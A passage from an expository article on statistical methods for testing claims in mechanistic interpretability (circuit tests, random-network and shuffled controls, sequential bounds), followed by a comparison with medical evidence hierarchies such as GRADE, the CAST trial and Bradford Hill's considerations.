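The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. Holm's version applies this threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/143 to the next, and so on until a test fails. It gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. Researchers who screen thousands of neurons may prefer a less strict correction that limits the share of false positives among their findings.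 *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists such screening as work statisticians could take on.

Researchers can also test all the heads on one set of prompts and then retest only the apparent successes on new prompts. Of seven false positives, about 0.35 on average would pass again at the 5% level. The new prompts also give a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because the heads that did best in the first round probably scored well partly by luck. This may be one reason the gap between groups of features in Gemma-2-9B narrowed on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the ranking. But if the new prompts come from the same templates, they will share any peculiarities of those templates.

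Few components have an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts, nearly all of them will show a statistically significant effect. Researchers then learn more by comparing a component's effect with those of randomly chosen components than with zero.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from programs. Another two came from GPT-2 small. These were the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two came from small transformers. They were an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

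They derived three strict tests from the idea of a perfect circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do better than the whole model on about half of the inputs (between 40 and 60%).
- **Independence.** When researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the whole model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one. To see how much a useless connection matters, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the added connections and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times per circuit and applied the Bonferroni correction.

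| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beat the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Equal to the model by construction | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | 3% | Passed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | 24% | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | 7% | Failed | Failed |
| Docstring | 10% | Failed | Unclear |

None of the four circuits from trained networks passed the equivalence test. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, because the main text reports a pass but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections did significantly better than the useless ones. About half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, could be removed without much change in faithfulness.

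Passes on the equivalence and independence tests also call for some caution. A circuit passes when researchers find no significant difference or relationship, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real failure, and they used 40 sequences of text for the induction circuit.

They also ran an easier test, comparing each circuit with 100 random circuits built from random paths between input and output. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% level, that it beats more than 90% of all such random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits that contained 30%.

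Random circuits of equal size are a weaker control. Khadka found that they had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven behaviours used to test the program, compared with at least 0.82 for the circuits the program found. Those circuits had between about 480 and 1,175 of the 32,000 connections. That many connections drawn at random will rarely form an unbroken route from the names to the answer, so almost any sensible search would do better.

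Removing any of the four circuits from trained networks did more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size from the rest of the same network. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt, though not when they replaced them with zeros. This may be because a network with only some activations replaced has to combine contradictory information from two prompts, while a network with all of them replaced processes only the other prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

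### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test whether they picked the right connections within a network by comparing their circuit with a random one. They can also run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, to see whether it would lead them to report a mechanism where none exists.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features from trained and random transformers. Automated scores of how interpretable the features were did not separate the two. Features from a random transformer can score well because even a random transformer gives each word its own vector. A feature may therefore respond only to "baseball" and get an accurate label, although training never gave the network any use for that feature. So a high score isn't evidence that the network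 has learned a feature. The result doesn't imply that trained and random networks have the same features.

*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a significance test. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT. Linear probes on every layer predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even in a random network, averaged word vectors carry some information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that "wonderful" is good and "awful" is bad. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only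 the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than over the usual baseline.

The layers that failed the control still contain the information, as the paper points out, but the probe's accuracy there is not evidence that training put it there. Among other controls, randomising a single block tests whether that block contributes, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is fitting noise. *The Dead Salmons* describes beating a random network as a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all clear it.

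### Changes of matched size

Ablating a block removes what it computed but also disturbs the rest of the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separated the two effects. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the patches of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced one block's output at a time with its mean, which shifts the residual stream by a vector Δ. As a control, they shuffled the entries of Δ before adding it. If Δ is (3, 0, −4), the shuffled version might be (−4, 3, 0). Shuffling preserves the length of Δ, which is 5 here, but removes its connection with what the block computed.

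The test used 50,000 images. In the smallest of three models, replacing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount, averaging 0.016 points more over the 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from 0.016 points less to 0.044 points more.

Removing an attention block from MambaVision lowered the score by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.18 for a Mamba block. Without the control, this difference might suggest that attention blocks contribute more, but the network was also more sensitive to shuffled changes at the attention blocks' positions. Attention blocks always come last within a stage, so the experiment can't show whether the larger drop is due to their type or their position.

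The control did detect real effects in two other image models. Removing a block's output did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled change in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because MambaVision loses so little accuracy when a block's output is removed. Kousar and Zia also compared the effects specific to a block's content with the total damage, where 0 means no specific effect and 1 means specific effects as large as the total damage. The smallest MambaVision scored 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24, while DeiT-Small scored 0.91.

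Single blocks may also matter little because other blocks can replace them. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest model together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks, using one shuffle per stage to keep the changes aligned, lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points. The blocks' content clearly matters, although this hardly showed in the tests of single blocks.

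The control is also a random sample. In the largest model, three blocks seemed to have specific roles when the researchers used one shuffle as the control, with effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. With ten shuffles, the effects shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 points, and none was significant.

Shuffling can be too weak a control for a direction fitted to data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a specific wrong option. In three models, the added sentence made that option 64 to 68 percentage points more common as an answer, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model still uses the expert's choice when it explains its answer.

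In the strongest case, a fitted direction almost perfectly recovered which option the expert had named (it accounted for 95% of the variance). Changing activations along this direction affected the explanation step more than changing them along a random direction with matched geometry. That would normally count as a success, but another direction, fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the causal claim is "not established", which leaves open the possibility that the model uses the information in a way the test missed.

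### Whether the same circuit comes back

Researchers can test how stable a circuit is by repeating the search on a new sample of prompts and comparing the results. If two searches each return 100 connections and 60 appear in both, the overlap is 60 out of 140 distinct connections, or 43%. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this kind of variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. According to *The Dead Salmons*, the circuits varied with minor experimental choices.

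Repeated searches for a circuit can return different connections even when the mechanism is stable, because two connections may do the same job and a search may find only one of them. Researchers who publish a circuit could report how often each connection appears across repeated searches, so that readers can tell the constant connections from the interchangeable ones.

Training a network again can also change the circuit. *FlyHack* (2026) examines flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system constrained by a map of the fly's neural connections. Even with this constraint, the circuits that met the paper's criterion differed between trained models in the same set and depended on how the researcher represented a circuit. There is little reason to expect better agreement between ordinary transformers, which have no such constraint.

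Whether a result recurs may depend on how loosely researchers state it. In all three sizes of MambaVision, one attention block in the last stage did significantly more damage than its shuffled control. It was the second of the stage's two attention blocks in the smallest model and the first in the larger models. The claim that an attention block in the last stage matters therefore holds for all three models, but the more specific claim that the last attention block matters does not. Kousar and Zia could not check other training runs because the developers had released only one trained model of each size.

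A few successful repetitions leave a lot of uncertainty. If a mechanism appears in five out of five training runs, its true recurrence rate could still be as low as 55%, since at that rate it would appear in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The tools used to study the mechanism may also vary from one training run to the next. Heap and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).

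### Bounds that allow repeated looks

Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when the answer looks clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of prompts has about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Asiaee, provides bounds that hold at every look at once. For a score between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval with error probability δ extends

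√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

to either side of the average after n tests. With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, that is 0.030. To allow any number of looks, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller probabilities add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong is at most 5%. The interval then extends 0.070 to either side.

A second version gives much tighter bounds when the scores vary little. Suppose researchers want to show that the true average is above 0.9. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets before each test that the score will exceed 0.9. After a score s, the gambler's capital changes by a factor of

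1 + λ(s − 0.9),

where λ is the size of the bet, at most 0.5. If the true average is 0.9 or less, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore rule out an average of 0.9 or less as soon as it reaches 20, whenever that happens. With bets of 0.5 and a perfect score on every test, the capital grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 tests.

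Correcting for many components requires relatively little extra data under this method. For 144 heads, the Bonferroni correction raises the target from 20 to 2,880, and reaching it takes 164 perfect scores instead of 62.

Asiaee applied both versions to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, restoring sets of 3 to 13 heads in corrupted prompts. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The betting method certified after 357 tests that the 13-head set recovers at least 0.95, while the simpler method had not done so after 2,000.

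But the three name movers alone recovered 0.964. They write the answer, so restoring them restores most of the output regardless of how the earlier heads work. A precise bound on recovery is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the proposed circuit is right.

A test on a network that reads handwritten digits has a similar limitation. Asiaee simplified the network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, even a random choice of units agreed with the original network on 95% of interchange interventions, enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement for the random choice fell to 52%, and none of the better methods reached 90% either. A certificate therefore needs a random control and a clear statement of which interventions it covers. Asiaee acknowledges that the method measures a chosen score reliably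 but can't establish that the score captures the mechanism.

### Predicting before intervening

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Before seeing the test data, researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism and fix the criterion for success. They test the prediction on new networks, then intervene on the mechanism at different strengths, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

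Bugaud tested a claimed mechanism in Elman networks, a simple early design that processes a sequence one item at a time and passes an internal state forward. The mechanism involved dimensions of that state that don't change with the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold set in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the actual positives. Altering the weights of the supposed mechanism broke it in all 393 cases. The claim also held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. If those 160 cases were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 1.9%.

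Of the 15 hypotheses that Bugaud considered, 13 failed their preregistered thresholds. Knowing about the failures helps readers judge the two that passed, because a researcher who tried 15 ideas and reported only the two successes would look the same as one who tried only two and was right about both.

The procedure is difficult to apply to large language models because it requires a population of networks. Researchers can train 300 small networks cheaply, but not 300 large ones. With a single model, they can hold back prompts instead, but the claim then covers only that model. Eftekharizadeh, for example, developed each test on one set of questions, fixed the remaining choices on a second and ran the final analysis once, on a third.

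Researchers also have to decide in advance how much testing a claim needs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes estimating this with a small pilot, then registering the claim together with its testing budget, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Registration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the best, but it can't correct a poor choice of control. The claim would have passed if Eftekharizadeh had registered only the comparison with a random direction.

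## Rankings of evidence in medicine and how far they apply to networks

Medical researchers rank types of study, according to their design, by how much weight a doctor should normally give them. In this ranking, called an **evidence hierarchy**, randomised trials come near the top and reasoning about how the body works comes last. A similar ranking for neural networks might always place an ablation on thousands of prompts above a close study of one prompt. Whether it should depends on why doctors rank studies this way and whether their reasons also hold for networks.

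The rankings belong to evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the movement's founders were reacting to doctors' reliance on expert judgement. An expert who prescribes a drug and sees the patient recover may credit the drug, although the patient might have recovered anyway.

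### Two medical rankings

Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, reproduce two influential rankings. One is GRADE, which the British health institute NICE advocated in 2009. Under GRADE, the type of study sets the starting grade, which is high for a randomised trial, low for an observational study and very low for any other evidence. Reviewers then lower the grade for flaws in the study, inconsistent results, sparse data or signs that researchers left out unfavourable results. They raise it by one step if at least two observational studies consistently show that a treatment more than doubles or more than halves a risk, with no plausible alternative cause. A more than fivefold change can raise it by two steps, from low past moderate to high.

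The other ranking comes from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. Its 2011 version has a separate order for each kind of question. For the question whether a treatment helps, the order is:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials or of single-patient trials |
| 2 | One randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Study that follows treated and untreated groups without randomising them |
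| 4 | Series of cases, comparison of people with and without the outcome, or comparison with past patients |
| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning |

Mechanism-based reasoning means inferring from knowledge of the body that a treatment ought to work. In a single-patient trial, researchers vary the treatment over time in one person and record what changes. The Oxford group ranks reviews of such trials among the top-level evidence, and ranks a series of cases without a comparison three levels lower, however many patients it includes. The group evidently gives more weight to having a comparison than to the number of people.

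The ranking of evidence depends on the question. The best evidence of how common a problem is comes from a current random-sample survey of the local population, and the ranking for that question doesn't include randomised trials.

### Confounding and randomisation

Randomised trials rank above observational studies mainly because of confounding. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Without it, 90% of mildly ill patients and 30% of severely ill patients recover. Doctors give the drug to 80 severely ill and 20 mildly ill patients, and 52 of them recover. They leave 20 severely ill and 80 mildly ill patients untreated, and 78 of them recover. The drug seems to lower the recovery rate by 26 points because most of the patients who got it were severely ill.

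Severity is a *confounder* here, because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Researchers who have recorded severity can compare mild cases with mild and severe with severe, and they will find the 10-point difference in recovery rates. They can't make such a comparison for a cause nobody has thought of. But if they assign the drug at random, the two groups will tend to have the same mix of patients, in both known and unknown respects. With equal numbers of mild and severe cases in each group, about 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones recover.

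Randomisation balances groups only on average. If researchers divide ten severe and ten mild cases at random into two groups of ten, there is an 18% chance that one group gets at least seven of the severe cases. In a large trial, such an uneven split is practically impossible. Patients may also feel better because they know they are getting the real drug, so researchers try to hide who gets it.

### Drugs that worked on the heartbeat and raised deaths

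Doctors rank mechanism-based reasoning last partly because it has misled them. Some people who survive a heart attack die within months because their heart rhythm fails. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed irregular beats, and they reasoned that these drugs would prevent some of the deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this by comparing such drugs with a placebo. It randomised only patients in whom a drug could suppress the irregular beats. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide:

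| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference highly significant. The trial's organisers had already stopped the use of both drugs.

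The first step of the reasoning was correct, since the drugs did suppress irregular beats in these patients. The mistake was to assume that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths, and measuring heartbeats alone could not have revealed it. According to the final report, the mechanisms by which the drugs raised the death rate remained unknown.

### The case for assessing mechanisms alongside trials

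In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers normally have to establish both a correlation and a mechanism before they can claim that A causes B. The correlation between A and B must remain after allowing for other causes of B, and the mechanism must link A to B in a way that can account for the correlation. This is known as the **Russo–Williamson thesis**.

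The argument for considering mechanisms as well as correlations is that a correlation can have many explanations. British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen over time, but neither affects the other. Even a randomised trial can produce a correlation that nobody should read as causal. In one published trial, researchers randomly chose some former hospital patients, years after their illness, and prayed for them. The records showed that these patients had spent less time in hospital than the others. Most people will put this down to chance, because no known mechanism could make a prayer shorten a stay that is already over.

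Knowing a mechanism isn't enough either, because another may counteract it. Exercise burns calories but also increases appetite, so nobody can predict from the first effect alone whether people who exercise will lose weight. Clarke and colleagues conclude that trials and evidence about mechanisms make up for each other's weaknesses. A trial shows the net effect of all the mechanisms, and evidence about mechanisms helps rule out confounding and coincidence.

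Their main example is a British trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis. After six months, 51% of the 55 patients who received it had improved considerably, compared with 8% of the 52 who had only bed rest. By then, 7% of the streptomycin group and 27% of the control group had died. But the researchers also found that the bacteria had become resistant by the end of the second month in 63% of the cases they examined, so they reported the result cautiously. Five years later, 58% of the streptomycin group and 67% of the control group had died, a difference that was no longer significant. Knowing about resistance also suggested adding a second drug. In the next trial, among patients who still had detectable bacteria after six months, the bacteria were fully sensitive to streptomycin in 89% of those on both drugs and 21% of those on streptomycin alone.

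Clarke and colleagues do not want doctors to accept any plausible story about the body. They suggest grading evidence for a mechanism by five criteria:

- Independent methods confirm the same feature of the mechanism.
- Independent research groups confirm it.
- Researchers have found a large share of the features they proposed.
- Similar mechanisms are known elsewhere.
- The mechanism appears under a wide range of conditions.

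Failures count against the claim in the same way. The criteria are in no particular order, and Clarke and colleagues call them preliminary. They also warn that some real mechanisms are fragile, so a poor result on the last criterion doesn't prove that a mechanism is an artefact.

### Objections to the thesis

Stegenga, in *Evidence of effectiveness* (2022), uses Bayes' theorem to examine the dispute. The theorem combines how probable a claim was beforehand with how well it explains new evidence. Suppose a trial result is 20 times as likely if a treatment works as if it doesn't. If the probability that the treatment works was 50% before the trial, the result raises it to 95%. If it was 1 in 10,000, as some might say of prayers for past patients, the result raises it to only 0.2%. Knowledge of mechanisms is one of the main things that determine the starting probability.

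This makes mechanisms relevant, but it doesn't make evidence about them necessary in every case. James Lind's trial of citrus fruit against scurvy, reported in 1753, is a familiar counterexample. The sailors who received citrus recovered and the others did not, although nobody knew about vitamins. Williamson answers that a strong trial result is itself evidence that some mechanism exists. Stegenga finds this unconvincing because the requirement could then be met without any information about the steps between cause and effect, and in practice would differ little from relying on trials alone.

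The thesis is ambiguous about how much must be known about a mechanism. Williamson insists that it requires establishing only that a mechanism exists, not its details. That version is compatible with Lind's case, but it is easy to satisfy. If the thesis also required the details, Lind's readers would have had to wait for them before accepting his conclusion.

Stegenga also objects to how defenders of the thesis use the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that handwashing by doctors reduced deaths from childbed fever. Other doctors accepted this only once there was a theory to explain it. Defenders cite this as an example of scientists following the thesis, but thousands of people died because of the delay, so it is a poor example to follow. Stegenga still defends a modest role for mechanisms. Even deciding to let a trial settle the matter depends on judging that the claim was neither absurd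 nor obvious beforehand, and that judgement usually draws on knowledge of mechanisms.

Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, question whether evidence about mechanisms is a separate kind of evidence. For example, according to one theory of crime, potential offenders take broken windows as a sign that nobody will punish them. Researchers could test a policy of cracking down on minor offences by randomly choosing the neighbourhoods where police apply it. They could test the mechanism by randomly varying the visible signs of disorder instead. Both are randomised experiments on whether one thing makes a difference to another, and the second simply tests a link on the way from policy to outcome.

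Marchionni and Reijula argue that mechanistic evidence has no place of its own in a hierarchy, because hierarchies rank methods and researchers can study mechanisms with almost any method. The Oxford group gives its lowest rank to inferences from what people already believe about mechanisms, not to experiments that test a particular link. This answers part of Clarke and colleagues' complaint about the hierarchies, but it doesn't make information about mechanisms any less useful.

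### Whether mechanisms let in bias

Other critics fear that giving weight to mechanisms would make evaluations easier to manipulate. Jeremy Howick argues that drug companies could use a plausible mechanism to get around the demand for trials. Andreoletti and Teira point out that a rule such as "approve the drug after two positive trials" leaves less room for outside pressure than a standard that requires judgement. Sung and Holman cite aducanumab, which received accelerated approval in the United States largely on mechanistic evidence, and its maker later abandoned the drug.

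Jones and colleagues reply that calling mechanistic studies biased as a class is a category mistake, because these studies can be randomised trials, laboratory experiments, simulations or interviews, each with its own biases. Reviewers can check each study with a tool made for its design, as they already do for trials. They have less opportunity to choose convenient studies if they have to consider all the relevant ones. Requiring both a correlation and a mechanism also makes it harder to declare that a treatment works.

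They also argue that studies with different biases act as checks on each other. If two studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly supporting a claim, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is only 4%. But if both have the same flaw, the chance may still be 20%, so this argument holds only as far as the biases are independent.

The worry about judgement is harder to answer. *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* (Williamson, 2021) describes reviews of whether the Zika virus causes birth defects. The reviewers considered mechanisms in different ways, without exact rules for combining the evidence, and reached different conclusions. Strict procedures can limit this problem. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has separate groups assess studies of humans, animals and mechanisms before they reach a joint verdict. For three chemicals it reviewed in 2018, the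 group on mechanisms had 15 members, more than any other group. The agency has completed over a thousand such evaluations, which shows that the approach is practical, though not that its verdicts are right.

### A different question for networks

These philosophers write about medicine and social policy, not neural networks. The comparisons with networks that follow are extrapolations from their arguments, and the earlier experiments are only illustrations.

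A trial tests whether a treatment changes an outcome, and averaging an ablation over thousands of prompts is much like running one. It measures whether removing a head lowers the logit difference, and by how much. Like CAST, it can give a clear result without revealing the reason. A claim about a mechanism is about how the network produces an output, so large ablation studies don't belong at the top of a hierarchy of evidence for such claims.

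The Russo–Williamson thesis doesn't transfer directly to networks either. In medicine, people may reasonably doubt that any mechanism links a prayer to a past illness. In a network, some mechanism certainly links the input to the output, because the weights determine every step between them. Researchers want to know the details of that mechanism, which Williamson's version of the thesis leaves open. Marchionni and Reijula's account fits networks better because it focuses on the separate links in a proposed pathway, and researchers can test each link by changing it and measuring the next.

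The mechanism-based reasoning that medicine ranks low predicts a treatment's effect from a mechanism. Researchers who study networks mostly infer a mechanism from measured effects, so the low rank isn't a reason to distrust their work. But they can make the mistake that CAST exposed with heart drugs if they predict an intervention's effect from an incomplete account of a circuit. For example, removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small should have ruined its answer, but backup heads took over.

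### Running the same input twice

Because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated, a trial has to compare different people. Let y₁ be a person's outcome with the treatment and y₀ the outcome without it. The difference between the two groups is then

average y₁ of the treated − average y₀ of the untreated = average effect on the treated + (average y₀ of the treated − average y₀ of the untreated).

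The term in brackets is the confounding. In the example with mild and severe cases, 42% of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, compared with 78% of the untreated patients. The equation gives 52 − 78 = 10 + (42 − 78), so confounding of −36 points outweighs the drug's 10-point benefit. Randomisation makes this term zero on average, but nobody can check that it is zero in a particular trial, because the treated patients' y₀ is unobservable.

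When researchers run the same prompts through a network with and without an ablation, the two groups are identical, so the term in brackets is exactly zero. If the network's output is partly random, researchers can compare the logits instead. The main reason for ranking randomised trials above other studies therefore largely disappears, and assigning some prompts to ablation and others to a control group would only add noise.

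The closest medical counterpart to an intervention on one prompt is the single-patient trial. In a patient, the effects of one treatment period may carry over into the next, and the illness may change in the meantime. A network with fixed weights starts each run in the same state, so an intervention on one prompt is better evidence than an ordinary single-patient trial in these respects, and much better than a case report. An attribution graph that nobody has tested by intervening is closer to a case report. For general claims, though, the Oxford group gives its top rank to reviews of single-patient trials, and researchers studying networks likewise need results from many prompts.

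Confounding returns when researchers compare different texts, components or models instead of two runs on the same prompt. A probe that compares true statements with false ones may detect a difference in wording rather than in truth. A comparison of MambaVision's attention blocks with its Mamba blocks confounds the type of block with its position. Two language models may differ in size, training data and much else. Researchers therefore need matched texts, or networks trained to differ in only one respect.

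### Problems that remain

Rerunning a prompt with an intervention shows the intervention's total effect, including side effects such as spoofing or the opening of a dormant route. Randomisation wouldn't separate out these side effects, because they occur in every run with the intervention and in none without it. Likewise, a trial of a pill that contains two active substances measures their joint effect.

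Stegenga's way of representing bias shows how much such side effects matter. He adds up all the ways in which a result could have come about, including one for each bias. Suppose a patch changes a network's answer as predicted, and these (invented) probabilities held beforehand:

| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed mechanism is right | 50% | 80% |
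| It is wrong, but the patch opens another route | 20% | 80% |
| It is wrong, and there is no such route | 30% | 5% |

After the result, the probability of the mechanism is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.16 + 0.015), or 70%. If separate checks had already reduced the second possibility to 5% and raised the third to 45%, the same result would give 86%. Checks aimed at the alternative route, or comparisons with random changes of equal size, would change the second row, but running the patch on ten thousand more prompts from the same templates would not.

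The choice of inputs matters as much in experiments on networks as the choice of patients does in medical trials. GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects was studied with prompts built from 15 templates, so the results may not hold for ordinary text. A claim about how often a network uses a mechanism resembles the Oxford question about how common a problem is. The best evidence for such a claim would come from a random sample of the texts the network processes, rather than from a larger experiment on selected prompts.

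Selective reporting is probably easier with networks than with patients, because an experiment takes only minutes. Blinding is still useful because researchers have expectations about the result, even though a network has none about its treatment. Someone who names features by hand, for example, could do so without knowing which result the theory predicts.

Even a perfect experiment does not show that its finding holds elsewhere. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme that taught mothers about nutrition improved their children's health. A similar programme in Bangladesh largely failed because paternal grandmothers there often decided what the family ate. Following the philosopher Daniel Steel, Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing the mechanisms in the two places, particularly at the steps where they are most likely to differ. Researchers who want to extend a finding about a circuit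 in GPT-2 to a newer model could start by comparing the steps that depend most on the model's design, since a match at the output alone would not be enough.

Using different methods does not always satisfy the criterion of independence. If researchers run ablation, patching and probing on the same sentence templates, any peculiarity of the templates can distort all three results. Two laboratories that use the same software and prompts are hardly independent either.

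### What an average can hide

Suppose half of all patients would score 5 without a treatment and 6 with it, and the other half would score 6 without it and 5 with it. The treatment changes everyone's score, but the average effect is

½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.

In a randomised trial, both groups will be about half fives and half sixes. The result would be the same for a useless treatment, even in a larger trial. In a network, researchers who rerun each prompt see an effect of +1 or −1 every time. They can report the average absolute effect, which is 1 here, and the share of prompts on which the effect is positive.

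Marchionni and Reijula acknowledge that averages can hide opposite effects on individuals, and they recommend dividing the population into more uniform groups. This works only if researchers divide it by the right property. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1 when Mary comes first in the sentence and lowers it by 1 when John does. Grouping the prompts by name order gives averages of +1 and −1, but grouping them by whether the sentence mentions a store or a park gives an average of 0 in both groups.

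Clarke and colleagues advise doctors to use evidence about mechanisms to choose such groups, and the same advice makes sense for networks. A researcher who suspects that a head signals the order of the names has a reason to divide the prompts by that order. With networks, researchers can also sort the prompts by their individual effects and look for what the prompts in each half have in common. They should then test the pattern on new prompts.

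Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference by one path and subtracts 1 by another on every prompt, ablating it never changes the logit difference. This is the same problem as with exercise and appetite, and grouping the prompts differently doesn't solve it. Researchers have to block one path at a time, which doctors can rarely do in a patient.

### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

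Before evidence hierarchies became common, many medical researchers used a list that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. He had earlier persuaded the British authorities to run the streptomycin trial. His subject in 1965 was disease caused by the environment, where researchers often can't run experiments on people. He offered nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, and he regarded none of them as indispensable. The last column is an extrapolation to networks:

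| Consideration | In medicine | Possible counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The association is strong | The effect is larger than for random components |
| Consistency | It recurs in different studies | It recurs with new prompts and replacement values |
| Specificity | The cause is linked to this disease and not to others | The component affects this task and not others |
| Temporality | The cause comes before the disease | The component comes before the step it supposedly affects |
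| Gradient | A larger dose has a larger effect | A stronger intervention has a larger effect |
| Plausibility | The claim fits current biology | The component's weights could perform the operation |
| Coherence | It doesn't conflict with the known course of the disease | It doesn't conflict with the network's known errors |
| Experiment | Experiments support it | Ablation or patching supports it |
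| Analogy | Similar causes have similar effects | Similar networks contain a similar circuit |

Clarke and colleagues approve of the list because it balances evidence of correlation with evidence of mechanisms. But its entries carry different weight in networks than in medicine. Temporality can be hard to establish for a slow disease, but it is nearly automatic in a network, since a later layer can't affect an earlier one while the network processes the same token. It can therefore help rule out a proposed route, but it provides almost no support for one. Specificity is a poor guide because many heads and neurons take part in several tasks.

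When Anthropic's researchers inserted features for synonyms into Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect depended on the dose, but it required a dose that the model may never produce itself. Researchers testing for a dose-response gradient in a network should therefore check whether the effect appears within the normal range of activations, as well as whether it grows with the dose.

Plausibility counts for more in the study of networks than in medicine, because researchers can read a network's weights and sometimes calculate whether a component could do what they claim. In medicine, as Bradford Hill admitted, plausibility depends on the biological knowledge of the day. For the small network that adds numbers on a clock, the weights were among the best evidence for the proposed algorithm.

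### A ranking from brain mapping

Neuroscientists have a more closely related ranking. In 2022, Siddiqi and colleagues reviewed methods for mapping the functions of the human brain and proposed placing them on a continuum of causal strength. Brain imaging, which shows where activity correlates with a behaviour, provides weaker causal information than studies of what changes after brain damage or electrical stimulation.

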